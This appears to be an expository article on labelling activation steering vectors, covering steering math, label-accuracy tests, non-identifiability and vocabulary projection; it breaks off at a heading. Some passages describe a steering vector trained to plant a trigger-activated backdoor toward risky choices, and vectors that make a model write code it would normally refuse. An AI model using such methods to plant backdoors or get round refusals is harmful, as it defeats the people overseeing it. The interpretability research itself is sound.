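# Translating activation steering vectors into natural-language descriptions of their effects

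## Steering vectors and what a correct description must predict

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining the model or editing the prompt. While the model runs, an experimenter adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Depending on the vector, the model may flatter its user more, refuse more often or switch from English to French. People can't tell the effect by looking at the vector, which is several thousand numbers with no obvious meaning, so researchers have tried to translate steering vectors into words. Some project the vector onto the model's vocabulary or split it into features of a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary). Others insert the vector into a prompt and ask the model what it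 means, or feed it to a second model trained to describe activations. Each method produces a short description, called a label, which may be wrong.

### Where the vector enters the model

A language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Most current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what it receives. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, each part computes an update and adds it to a running total:

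h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + attention output + perceptron output

This running total is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and a standard function converts the scores into probabilities.

Since everything in the model communicates by addition to one stream, an experimenter can add something too. At a chosen layer, steering replaces the activation h with

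h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, sets how hard and in which direction to push. A negative α subtracts the vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, add v at every token position after the user's prompt, while Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, add it only at the last token. The remaining layers then process h′ exactly as they would process any other activation. Their computations are not linear, so the final change in the output depends on h as well as on v, and nobody can simply read it off the vector.

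Panickssery and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B Chat, a small conversational model, about a proposal to eat only dessert at every meal. When they added their sycophancy vector at layer 13 with α = 2, the model called the proposal a great idea. With α = −2, it warned about sugar, calories and fat.

### How researchers make steering vectors

The commonest recipe is the difference of means: average the activations on texts that show a behavior, average them on contrasting texts, and subtract. Panickssery and colleagues use pairs of texts that differ in a single token. One of their questions tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asks for its consent. Answer (A) consents and answer (B) does not. One copy of the question ends with the letter A, the other with the letter B, and the experimenters record the residual stream at that letter in both. Over N such questions,

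v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, letter showing the behavior) − a(question, opposite letter)]

where a( ) is the activation at the chosen layer. For any single pair the difference also contains whatever separates the letter A from the letter B. Averaging removes that part only if the letters change places across the dataset, which illustrates how easily a vector can pick up something its maker did not intend.

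Other researchers contrast instructions instead of answers. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) uses five system prompts that elicit a behavior and five negative ones, poses 20 questions, and averages activations over all response tokens. Both methods produce a candidate vector for every layer and token position. According to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers often choose among the candidates by hand, taking the one with the strongest or most interpretable effect.

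Function vectors come from worked examples of a task. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model will usually continue with "dirty", and some of its attention heads carry the information that the task is to find opposites. To find these heads, experimenters store each head's average output on such intact prompts. They then run the model on a scrambled prompt ("house → cold, eagle → small, clean →"), replace one head's output at a time with its stored average, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) defines the function vector as the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task with no examples in the prompt.

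Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by many small corrections, can also produce a steering vector. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, includes a vector w trained so that adding it to the activations makes a given set of responses more probable. It also tests linear probes, where w is trained so that the product h·w separates texts that contain a concept from texts that do not. The experimenters then add this w to the activations, although it was not trained by being added to them.

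### Why anyone wants the translation

A vector made for one purpose may have other effects. Barez and colleagues warn that adding a vector can affect several features at once, or can produce the desired behavior through unintended pathways. Experimenters can check for this by measuring other behaviors one at a time, as in the cross-steering tests of *Behavioral Couplings*, which add one behavior's vector and score a different behavior. Such tests cover only the behaviors the experimenter thought of, and a good label might name a change that nobody thought to test. An auditor who receives a vector of unknown origin, with no record of the texts used to make it, needs such a label even more. Even a full record of gradient training shows only what the vector had to achieve on the training texts. A dependable label would also reduce trial and error for someone choosing a vector to control a model.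 Wu and colleagues generated text at 14 steering strengths for every concept before settling on one. The results of such effort vary because steering is unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes small average effects on several datasets.

### Three things a label can describe

A steering vector's label may describe the texts used to make the vector, the inputs on which its direction is naturally active, or how adding it changes the model's output. These descriptions can differ greatly, as they do for the refusal vector that Panickssery and colleagues made for Llama 2 7B Chat.

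The source texts for the refusal vector are multiple-choice questions, written by GPT-4, in which one answer refuses and the other does not. "Refusing as opposed to complying" correctly describes these texts, whatever experiments on the model's output show.

To see when the direction is active, the researchers compared the vector with the model's unsteered activations at each token. In a reply to a user who wanted to hack a friend's Instagram account, similarity was positive on "I cannot help" and "I strongly advise against", and negative on the words that name the hack. A careful observer would describe the direction as active on "phrases that decline or warn".

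The researchers added the vector at layer 13 with a multiplier of 1 and had GPT-4 rate answers to 50 open-ended prompts for refusal on a ten-point scale. The average was 4.62 both with and without the vector, so a correct description of the vector's effect on refusal in that setting is "no measurable change". In the 13-billion-parameter version of the model, however, adding the corresponding vector raised the average probability of the refusing answer in multiple-choice questions from 0.78 to 0.86. It also lowered the average probability of the correct answer on a general-knowledge test from 0.63 to 0.59, which no one would expect from the descriptions "refusing" or "phrases that decline".

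The gap between activity and effect also appears with concepts other than refusal. Wu and colleagues built vectors for 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models and scored each method on detection and steering. They measured detection as the chance that a random text containing the concept scores higher than a random text without it. For steering, a language model rated how well the answers expressed the concept, followed the instruction and stayed fluent, and the combined score ran from 0 to 2.

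| Method | Detection | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Vector trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |

The three methods detect concepts almost equally well, but their steering scores differ more than fivefold. Part of that spread may reflect damaged text, since the combined score is lower for an answer that mentions the concept but ignores the question. Even so, how reliably a direction detects a concept is a poor guide to what adding it will do. The direction's activity depends on v and the text, while the effect of adding v also depends on how all the later layers process the result.

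Source texts can be misleading in a similar way. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) made vectors for the same targets from different texts. For an emoji-heavy style, one source was a set of finished answers full of emoji. Another contained only a question and the instruction to answer in that style, and the researchers read the activation at the last token, before any answer existed. Across three models and four families of tasks, vectors from instructions succeeded in about 48 percent of cases, while vectors from finished answers succeeded in only about 20 percent, even though finished answers display the behavior more plainly. Both figures are the best results over many layers and strengths, so they overstate how well the method works, but the comparison between them is fair.

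Ye and colleagues also found that activations read just before an answer contain much besides the target. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, these activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 with activations from the same closing question with no mention of the target, where 1 would mean the same direction. Subtracting this shared part raised the success rate of averaged vectors from 29 to 86 percent. A label that describes only the intended target leaves out anything else that averaging preserves.

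### Measuring whether a label is right

For anyone who intends to use a vector, the effect is what a label has to get right. Label accuracy is the share of new prompts on which the label leads a reader to the correct prediction about the output. To measure it:

1. The experimenter fixes the vector, the layer, the token positions and α, and sets aside a group of test prompts.
2. A person or an automatic method writes the label without access to the test prompts or to the answers the model gives to them.
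3. The model answers each test prompt twice, once with α = 0 and once with the chosen α.
4. A reader receives the label, the prompt and the unsteered answer. The steered answer stays hidden. The reader picks the expected change from a fixed list that includes "no change".
5. A judge who has not seen the label compares the two answers and records which change on the list took place.

Ordinary steering experiments already have what is needed to run the model in this way. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) split 100 items in half for training and testing, and included a run at α = 0 as a control. It also used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so differences between two answers cannot come from random word choice. The procedure adds a reader who has only words to work from.

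The reader's score should be compared with random guessing and with the score the reader gets from an unrelated label. Suppose the list has four entries and the reader is right on 70 prompts out of 100. Random guessing would give 25. (If one change is much more common than the others, always naming that one is the fairer baseline.) But strong steering damages text whatever the vector. Panickssery and colleagues saw quality fall at larger multipliers, and Wu and colleagues found that answers followed the instruction less well as strength grew, with every steering method they tried. A reader who knows this might score 45 with any label. The second comparison tests for this by giving the reader the label of an unrelated vector on the same prompts. If the reader scores 45 with that label, the label under test adds 25 points, not the 45 implied by the comparison with random guessing.

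### The maker's name is also a label

The name "corrigibility vector" records which texts the vector's maker contrasted, but papers use it as if it were an established description of the vector. Corrigibility is a willingness to let developers correct or modify the system. Panickssery and colleagues partly tested this description. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer on 50 held-out questions from 0.57 to 0.83. This confirms one predicted change, on questions in the format used to make the vector, but it does not compare the description with alternatives. In the slang question, the corrigible answer is also the "yes" answer. If many of the other questions share this pattern, "agreeing to requests" would predict the same rise.

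The name of their sycophancy vector describes its effects less accurately. In the same model, subtracting the vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, as the name implies. Adding it also lowered the probability, to 0.60, although a reader would expect a rise from the name. This second drop is small and was measured on 50 questions.

The clearest failure involves a seemingly indisputable name, "antonym". Opiełka and colleagues made three antonym function vectors in Llama 3.1 70B, one each from English word pairs, French word pairs and English multiple-choice questions. They added each vector to a prompt that mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with the word "salty". Without steering, the model gave "sweet" a probability of 2 percent.

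| Source of the "antonym" vector | Largest gains in probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 |
| French word pairs | "su" +31, "dou" +27 (beginnings of French words) |
| English multiple choice | opening bracket +53, "A" +1 |

A reader given the label "antonym" would predict "sweet" all three times and be right once. The label "antonym, in French" would do much better for the French pairs, and "opens a bracket" is the useful label for the multiple-choice vector. The researchers also built vectors from a different set of attention heads, selected because their outputs were similar for the same concept in any format. With these vectors, "sweet" gained most in all three cases, by 49, 54 and 35 points.

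## When the mathematics allows one description of a vector

The three "antonym" vectors needed three different labels even though they shared a name. Even a single vector may need more than one label, because the later layers respond differently to different prompts. Two very different vectors may also need the same label. Both possibilities follow from how a small change to an activation spreads to the output.

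### The effect to first order

Let o(h) be the list of scores that the model gives to the tokens in its vocabulary when the activation at the steered layer is h. For small α,

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + α J(h) v

J(h) is the Jacobian, a table with one row for each token and one column for each coordinate of the activation. Each entry is the rate at which that token's score changes as that coordinate increases. Multiplying the table by v gives a predicted change in every token's score.

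The slopes depend on h, and therefore on the prompt. Later layers multiply activations by one another (attention does this when it decides how much to copy from each position), so the slope in one coordinate depends on the values of the others. Suppose that the activation has only two coordinates and that the score of the token "merci" is their product, h₁h₂. Adding α times v = (1, 1) gives

h₁h₂ + α(h₁ + h₂) + α²

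The middle term is the first-order effect, and the Jacobian does not capture the last term. On a prompt where h = (2, 1), the score changes by 3α + α², so it rises at every positive strength. On a prompt where h = (−2, 1), the score changes by −α + α², so it falls by 0.25 at α = 0.5 and rises by 2 at α = 2.

The steering strength at which the higher-order terms start to matter in a real model has to be measured. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that effects are roughly linear for steering magnitudes between −1 and 1 and taper off beyond that range. Some tapering would occur even without higher-order terms, because a probability cannot exceed 1 however high the score rises. Strengths are also hard to compare between experiments, because α = 1 moves the activation ten times as far if the vector is ten times as long. The formula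 covers the scores for only one token. When the model writes a paragraph, each steered token becomes part of the prompt for the next one and changes both h and J(h).

### Global and local descriptions

A description of a vector's effect is global if it is true for every activation the experimenter adds the vector to, and local if it is true for only some of them. In the example, "raises the score of 'merci'" is local at α = 0.5 and global, over those two prompts, at α = 2.

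At one place in the model, the mathematics guarantees a global description. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, analyze the final activation λ, which the model multiplies by the unembedding matrix. The probability of a token y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), where γ(y) is the token's row in that matrix. For any two tokens a and b, then,

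log [P(a) / P(b)] = λ·(γ(a) − γ(b))

Adding a vector cu to λ changes this quantity by c u·(γ(a) − γ(b)), which does not contain λ. The odds between "queen" and "king" therefore shift by the same factor on every prompt, exactly, at any given strength. (What a user notices still varies, since on a prompt about tax law neither word becomes likely.)

The analysis covers only the representation just before the unembedding, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, and researchers seldom steer there. The survey also cites an investigation of refusal, sycophancy and several other behaviors in which steering a 28-layer model worked best at the 15th layer. Even after the last layer, models usually divide the activation by a measure of its size before computing scores, so the effect of a vector added before that division again depends on h.

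Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts also gives a single description. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measures an activation's effect on later outputs, averaged across many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). An average is informative about individual prompts only if the effect is similar across them. In the "merci" example, the slope along v is 3 on the first prompt and −1 on the second. Their average, 1, is too small for the first and has the wrong sign for the second. Real vectors can behave like this too. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) cites reports of vectors that push many individual examples the wrong way while the average effect is positive.

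### Different vectors with the same outputs

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's outputs cannot determine which steering vector produced them. Suppose that for some direction v₀ the product J(h)v₀ is zero. Then

J(h)(v + v₀) = J(h)v + J(h)v₀ = J(h)v

The directions that J(h) sends to zero form its null space. If the null space contains a nonzero vector v₀, then adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves the scores unchanged to first order, so infinitely many vectors share the effect of v.

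Suppose an activation has three coordinates, and J keeps the first two and ignores the third. The vectors v = (1, 0, 0) and v′ = (1, 0, 5) then have the same effect, although their cosine is 1/√26, or about 0.20. Suppose also that a labelling method has one reference direction along each axis, named "French", "formal" and "numerals", and gives every vector the name of the nearest one. It labels v "French" and v′ "numerals". If the first coordinate makes the model write French, both vectors do so, and "numerals" describes the direction of v′ but not its effect. Splitting a vector into several named features raises a further problem. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) note in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that more than one decomposition is possible once features can have negative coefficients.

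Venkatesh and Kurapath looked for this equivalence in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), they made a difference-of-means vector from 50 pairs of prompts. They then added a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it, steered with the sum on 100 held-out prompts, and scored the outputs with existing text classifiers. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen. In a larger test with 50 random vectors per trait, the average was below 0.2 for seven of the ten combinations of trait and model. The exceptions were sentiment in both models (0.265 and 0.291) and politeness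 in Llama (0.243).

They also compared each vector with one from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet d never exceeded 0.252 in absolute value. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two vectors that both leave a trait score almost unchanged would also show a small d. Each vector therefore also needs a comparison with an unsteered run.

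### How exact the equivalence is

The argument requires a direction that J(h) maps exactly to zero, and there may be none. Venkatesh and Kurapath give the Jacobian about 50,000 rows, one per token, and between 2,000 and 8,000 columns, so a direction in the null space would have to leave all 50,000 token scores unchanged. They acknowledge that the rank of J, the number of independent directions that affect the output, can equal the full dimension of the activation. They rely instead on an effective rank, which ignores directions whose effect per unit of length is below some small fraction, such as 1 percent, of the strongest direction's effect.

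This changes the claim from "no effect" to "a small effect per unit of length". Suppose J in the three-coordinate example multiplies the third coordinate by 0.01. Then v′ = (1, 0, 5) moves a third score by 0.05, which hardly matters, but (1, 0, 500) moves it by 5, so the vectors are interchangeable only up to a certain length.

The null space also depends on the prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent if they give the same outputs on all prompts at all strengths, but their proof uses the null space at one prompt. If on a second prompt J keeps the first and third coordinates, v and v′ differ by 5 in one of the scores, and no direction is null on both prompts. Adding prompts can shrink the shared null space but never enlarge it. Some null directions are different for every prompt. After the last layer, the model divides the final activation h by its size, so lengthening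 h leaves the normalized result the same, which makes each prompt's own h a null direction.

The published estimate of the null space does not settle the matter. Venkatesh and Kurapath found an effective rank of only 57 to 63 among Llama's 4,096 dimensions and 116 to 139 among the 2,048 they list for Qwen. But they computed these ranks from how activations vary over 200 prompts, while J describes how outputs respond to changes in activations. A direction along which activations seldom vary could still have a large effect when an experimenter pushes along it, and they acknowledge that they did not verify that the two spaces coincide. Moreover, 200 activations, one per prompt, can vary along at most 199 directions, so this method would assign most of the space to the null space in any model of this size. The null-space fractions they report, 94 and 86 percent, also do not follow from their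 own formula, which gives about 99 and 93 percent.

Another of their tests bears more directly on J. They gave the orthogonal vector the same length as v and measured how far the next-token scores moved. Adding it to v moved the scores 54 to 105 percent as far as v had moved them from the unsteered run, whereas adding a null direction would not have moved them.

Venkatesh and Kurapath nevertheless treat this test as support for their claim, because replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the scores even further. The first distance was 0.47 to 0.73 times the second. But replacing v also removes v's effect, which makes the second distance larger whether or not a null space exists. For formality in Llama, v moved the scores by 119 and the orthogonal vector moved them by 64. If two such shifts are at right angles, the distance between steering with v and steering with a random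 vector should be √(119² + 64²), or about 135, which is close to the measured distance of 137.

The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. On the prompts tested, a short random addition to a steering vector usually leaves the classifier's score for one trait almost unchanged. But in a comparison of different prompt sets, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisier classifiers.

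### More than 800 vectors for one behavior

Searching for equivalent vectors works much better than drawing them at random. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that induce the same behavior. They began with a layer-8 vector that makes Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model with 2,048-dimensional activations, answer in computer code. They then repeatedly used gradient descent to look for a new vector that produced similar activations at layer 16 while staying orthogonal to every vector found so far. Hundreds of the resulting vectors made the model write code in reply to a request it would normally refuse. Nadaf cites this result as a reason not to infer behavior from geometric similarity.

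This does not mean that the model has hundreds of separate mechanisms for writing code. In the three-coordinate example, (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −0.2) are exactly orthogonal, yet they act identically because their effect comes entirely from the first coordinate, which they share. More ignored coordinates allow more such vectors. But if n mutually orthogonal vectors all have cosine δ with one effective direction, nδ² cannot exceed 1, so for 800 vectors δ is at most about 0.035. Each vector would lie almost entirely in ignored directions and would have to be long to have a large enough component along the effective one. The new vectors were indeed longer, with lengths of about 20 compared with 7 for the original, and those that the researchers shortened to 7 no longer produced code.

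But a single effective direction cannot be the whole explanation. To first order, the average of several vectors with the same effect also has that effect, yet the average of the first two new vectors produced code only some of the time, and the average of the first 20 left the model refusing as usual. When the researchers lengthened such averages, the model wrote code again. The higher-order terms evidently matter at these lengths. "Writes code" is a good label for each vector at its own length, but it would be wrong for the average of those 20 without lengthening.

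### Directions for reading and directions for steering

The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent high-level concepts as directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* describes a weak version, in which this is true of some features, and a strong version, in which it is true of all or nearly all. Neither version establishes whether the direction that reveals a concept in a model's activations is also the one to add to steer the model.

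Park and colleagues distinguish a reading direction from a steering direction. The reading direction for male-to-female comes from the unembedding matrix, where "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" point roughly the same way. Its dot product with the final activation gives, up to a positive factor, the log-odds of the female word against the male one. The steering direction comes from activations. For example, it can be found by subtracting the activation for "He is the monarch of England," from the one for "She is the monarch of England," and adding it raises the odds of the female word without changing any concept that can vary independently of gender. This requires the steering direction to have a positive dot product with the reading direction for gender and a dot product of zero with the reading direction for each of the other concepts.

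Suppose activations have two coordinates, the reading direction for male-to-female is (1, 0), and the one for lowercase-to-uppercase is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the log-odds of both "female" and "uppercase" by 1, while adding (1, −1) raises only those of "female". "Female" therefore accurately describes what (1, 0) detects, but it is an incomplete description of (1, 0) as a steering vector, because adding it also makes uppercase more likely. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates the same geometry with the concepts "cat" and "happy", whose representation vectors overlap although a separate probe can read each concept perfectly. Such overlap may be one reason the linear probes in *AXBENCH* detected concepts well but steered badly.

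Park and colleagues turn a reading direction into a steering direction by multiplying it by the inverse covariance matrix of the unembedding rows. In LLaMA-2 7B, the converted male-to-female direction raised the odds of "queen" against "king" and left the odds of "King" against "king" unchanged. After "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely word and "king" dropped out of the top five. Independent concepts should also be at right angles under the new geometry, and most of the 27 concepts they tested nearly were. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. This objection weakens the geometric evidence but does not affect the steering result.

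*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a more general reason to distinguish the two kinds of direction. A model can be rewritten so that one activation coordinate is twice as large and the later weights compensate, leaving the function it computes unchanged. To keep its effect, a steering vector must then have twice its old entry in that coordinate, while a probe must have half. No fixed rule can convert one into the other under all such rewritings without also specifying how to measure lengths and angles. Cosines depend on that choice too. If the third coordinate of v′ = (1, 0, 5) shrinks a hundredfold, the vector becomes (1, 0, 0.05), and its nearest reference direction is now "French". Only some parts of a model can be rewritten this way. Yao and colleagues show that the queries and keys inside attention heads can, which makes ordinary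 cosines there arbitrary, but rewriting them doesn't change the residual stream.

Even in the final layer, the conversion may have to change with the prompt. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call the addition of a probe to an activation a "type mismatch". Their alternative, dual steering, adds the probe β to the average unembedding row, weighted by the model's current predictions, and then finds the activation that yields this new average. For a small step t, the change in the activation is approximately

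Δλ ≈ t Cov(γ | λ)⁻¹ β

The covariance is weighted by the same predictions, so Δλ varies from prompt to prompt. Under the paper's assumptions, this procedure changes the target concept with the least disturbance to everything else. In one example with Gemma-3-4B, directly adding a probe for third-person verbs gave probability to unrelated tokens such as "to", while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains". Knowing exactly what a probe detects therefore does not identify a fixed vector that produces the concept cleanly on every prompt.

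No comparable theorem covers the middle layers, but the two kinds of direction can differ there too. Nadaf tested function vectors for 12 tasks in six models and checked whether applying the unembedding matrix to the unsteered activations gave the right answer at any layer. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the answer was unreadable at every layer, and in three, steering failed although the answer was readable.

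### The class of effects behind a label

A label that describes an effect refers to a class of vectors and cannot single out one direction. The class contains all vectors whose effects on a stated set of prompts, at stated strengths, differ from those of v by less than some tolerance. It is large when there are few prompts or the test is crude, as with a classifier for one trait, and it shrinks as prompts are added or the test becomes finer. In the three-coordinate example, v′ is in the class of v when the set contains only the first prompt, but not after the second is added.

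The definition should also include what the experimenter does with the vector. Yao and colleagues cite work by Arditi and colleagues on a "refusal direction". Arditi and colleagues add the vector to activations in one experiment, where its length changes the result, and remove its direction from activations in another, where its length is irrelevant. Both experiments work, but the second cannot show the effect of adding the vector at a particular strength.

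We can therefore check any labelling method by finding a second vector whose measured effects on the test prompts match those of v, and labelling both. The wording may differ, but the two labels should lead a reader to the same predictions. Naming a vector by its nearest direction fails this check on v and v′, because the labels "French" and "numerals" would lead a reader to expect different text.

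## Reading the vector through the model's output vocabulary

A steering vector has the same number of coordinates as the model's final activation, so researchers can multiply it by the unembedding matrix too and see which tokens score highest. This method, vocabulary projection, needs no training, second model or test prompts. It names a vector by its nearest reference direction, with one reference direction for each token. In the earlier example, this kind of naming gave two equivalent vectors different labels, "French" and "numerals". How well the tokens describe a real vector's effect depends on what the vector does and how many layers follow it.

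### From a vector to a list of words

The procedure has four steps:

1. Apply the model's final normalization to the vector. This divides it by a measure of its size and multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight that the model learned in training.
2. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix to get one score per token.
3. Sort the tokens by score and keep the top of the list, usually somewhere between three and 50 tokens.
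4. Sum up those tokens in a phrase, which becomes the label.

If N is the final normalization and γ(y) is the row of the unembedding matrix for token y, the score is

score(y) = γ(y)·N(v)

With an activation h in place of v, this is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020.

Nadaf follows the first three steps and keeps 50 tokens. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) skips the normalization and ranks tokens by the cosine similarity between v and each row. The two methods can produce different lists because the normalization's learned weights scale some coordinates more than others and some tokens have longer rows.

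Neither version accounts for steering strength. Dividing by size cancels any positive multiplier, so a vector gets the same list at α = 0.5 as at α = 5, even if the model writes fluent text at the first strength and nonsense at the second. A negative α reverses the order, so the tokens at the bottom of the original list are the ones that subtracting the vector favors.

### The direct path and the later layers

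Adding αv changes the final activation in two ways. The vector itself stays in the residual stream until the end, which is its direct path to the output. It also changes the updates that the later layers compute. To first order, and before the final normalization,

change in final activation ≈ αv + αD(h)v

where D(h) describes how the later updates respond to small changes in h. Vocabulary projection keeps the first term and drops the second. For a vector added after layer 30 of a 32-layer model, the dropped term covers two layers. For a vector added after layer 4, it covers 28.

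The dropped term can contain everything of interest. Suppose activations have two coordinates, there is no final normalization, and the vocabulary has three tokens, with rows (1, 0) for "hot", (−1, 0) for "cold" and (0, 0.5) for the fragment "deo". One later layer adds −2h₁h₂ to the first coordinate. Reading the vector v = (0, 1) directly through the vocabulary gives "deo" as the top token. On the prompt "hot →", the activation is (1, 0), the later layer adds nothing, and the model repeats "hot". Adding v changes the activation to (1, 1), which the later layer turns into (−1, 1), so the model outputs "cold". On the prompt "cold →", where the activation is (−1, 0), adding v leads to a final activation of (1, 1), and the model outputs "hot".

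| | "hot" | "cold" | "deo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on "hot →" with v added | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Scores on "cold →" with v added | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Projection of v | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The vector makes this model give the opposite of whatever word it receives. Vocabulary projection would label it "deo".

Some real vectors also depend on the second term. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a steering vector to give Gemma 3 12B a backdoor, so that it would pick risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe options otherwise. Although they added the same vector at the last token of every prompt, the model behaved according to the trigger with nearly perfect accuracy on unseen examples of the kind used in training. The direct path pushes toward the same tokens whether or not the trigger is present, so it cannot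 produce this difference. Preliminary evidence suggests that attention does. The trigger stopped working when the researchers restored the last token's original queries, which determine where in the prompt that position gets information from.

### Vectors whose tokens fit the behavior

Wang and colleagues also found vectors with readable projections. They fine-tuned the same model to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, in scenarios that didn't indicate which was which. The fine-tuned model could then identify itself as risky or safe. The researchers had confined the fine-tuning to a small addition at one layer, and this addition pushed the activations along nearly the same line at all 40 tokens they examined. They averaged these pushes to get a steering vector.

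For the model trained to be safe, the top ten tokens at layer 22 include "cautious" and "cautions". Six others are words for lowering or reduction, in languages including English, Chinese, Kannada and Russian. The remaining two are "clarinet" and a Hindi word for "if" or "when". The list fits what the vector does well, but a reader who didn't already know the effect might label the vector "reduction" and expect text about falling numbers. The scores run from 0.08 for the first token to 0.07 for the tenth, so "cautious" and "clarinet" score almost the same.

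The researchers judged by hand whether each of the top ten tokens of the risk and safety vectors at layers 20 to 29 was related to risk or to safety, respectively. They knew what they were looking for, and the paper mentions no blinding. A harder and more informative test would have been to mix these lists with lists from unrelated vectors and have an outsider sort them. The share of fitting tokens did fall at roughly the same layers where the fine-tuning itself worked less well, which is some evidence that the researchers were not just being generous in their judgments.

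Vectors extracted in the same way for two other tasks did not appear interpretable. In one, the model learned distances and directions between real cities and an unnamed "City 12345", then had to work out which city it was. In the other, it learned the inputs and outputs of an unnamed Python function, such as 3x + 2, and had to describe the function. The vectors for the Python task did work, though less consistently than the fine-tuning they came from. Depth may partly explain the unreadable lists, since the best layer was 2 for the function 3x + 2 and 15 for the city of Tokyo, compared with 22 for the risk task. Another possible reason is that some concepts, such as "3x + 2", are not words in any vocabulary. Three tasks are too few to tell these explanations apart.

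Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors to improve mathematical reasoning. They added a trainable vector after every layer, froze the rest of the model, and rewarded correct final answers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised accuracy on a set of grade-school word problems from 66 to 87 percent, the same gain as retraining all the weights. They then gave each vector's top 50 tokens to the language model GPT-o3, which translated and sorted them into topics.

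At layer 30 the vector pointed to connecting words such as "because", "therefore" and "however", in several languages. At layer 17 it pointed to words like "correctness", "precision" and "confirmation". The researchers infer that the model uses its middle layers to verify each step of its reasoning. At layer 2 the vector pointed to programming terms and proper names, including "Pelosi", "Baldwin" and "Switzerland". The researchers attribute the programming terms to the resemblance between code and mathematical notation, and the names to the characters and places in word problems. But in their summary of the names, they connect them with news articles.

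The accuracy figures overstate this evidence. The gain comes from all the vectors together, so it does not confirm the reading of any single one. GPT-o3 was told to find explainable topics, and a language model told to do that will probably find some in almost any 50 words. Giving it the top tokens of a random vector would show how many it finds in that case. The people who interpreted the topics also knew that the vectors came from mathematics training. Sinii and colleagues warn that later layers may modify the signal, which matters most for the vector at layer 2.

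*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) lets readers compare token lists with steering results for vectors representing the emotion "surprise" in Gemma-2-9B. The vectors were made with four methods: difference of means; RepE and PCA, which find directions along which activations vary most; and the paper's own method, CCS, which removes the variation that a concept shares with other concepts. The scores below rate how strongly the steered text expresses the intended emotion, from 0 to 100.

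| Method | Top three tokens for "surprise" | Average score over all emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | "wow", "trembling", "prelude" | 78.9 |
| RepE | "wow", "prelude", "trembling" | 78.4 |
| PCA | "disappeared", "murdered", "washable" | 77.5 |
| CCS | "suddenly", "shocking", "unexpectedly" | 89.4 |
| No steering | | 23.2 |

The best method has the most fitting tokens. PCA steers nearly as well as the difference of means, but a reader could not tell this from its tokens for surprise, which include "disappeared", "murdered" and "washable". The scores are averages over seven emotions, so the result for surprise alone may differ, and the paper presents the token lists as illustrations. In its other illustration, for the concept of dates in computer code, the difference of means yields "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", while CCS yields "=datetime", "_utc" and ".strftime".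 Xenos and colleagues add that such projections do not directly measure how token probabilities change when the model writes.

### Function vectors with unreadable tokens

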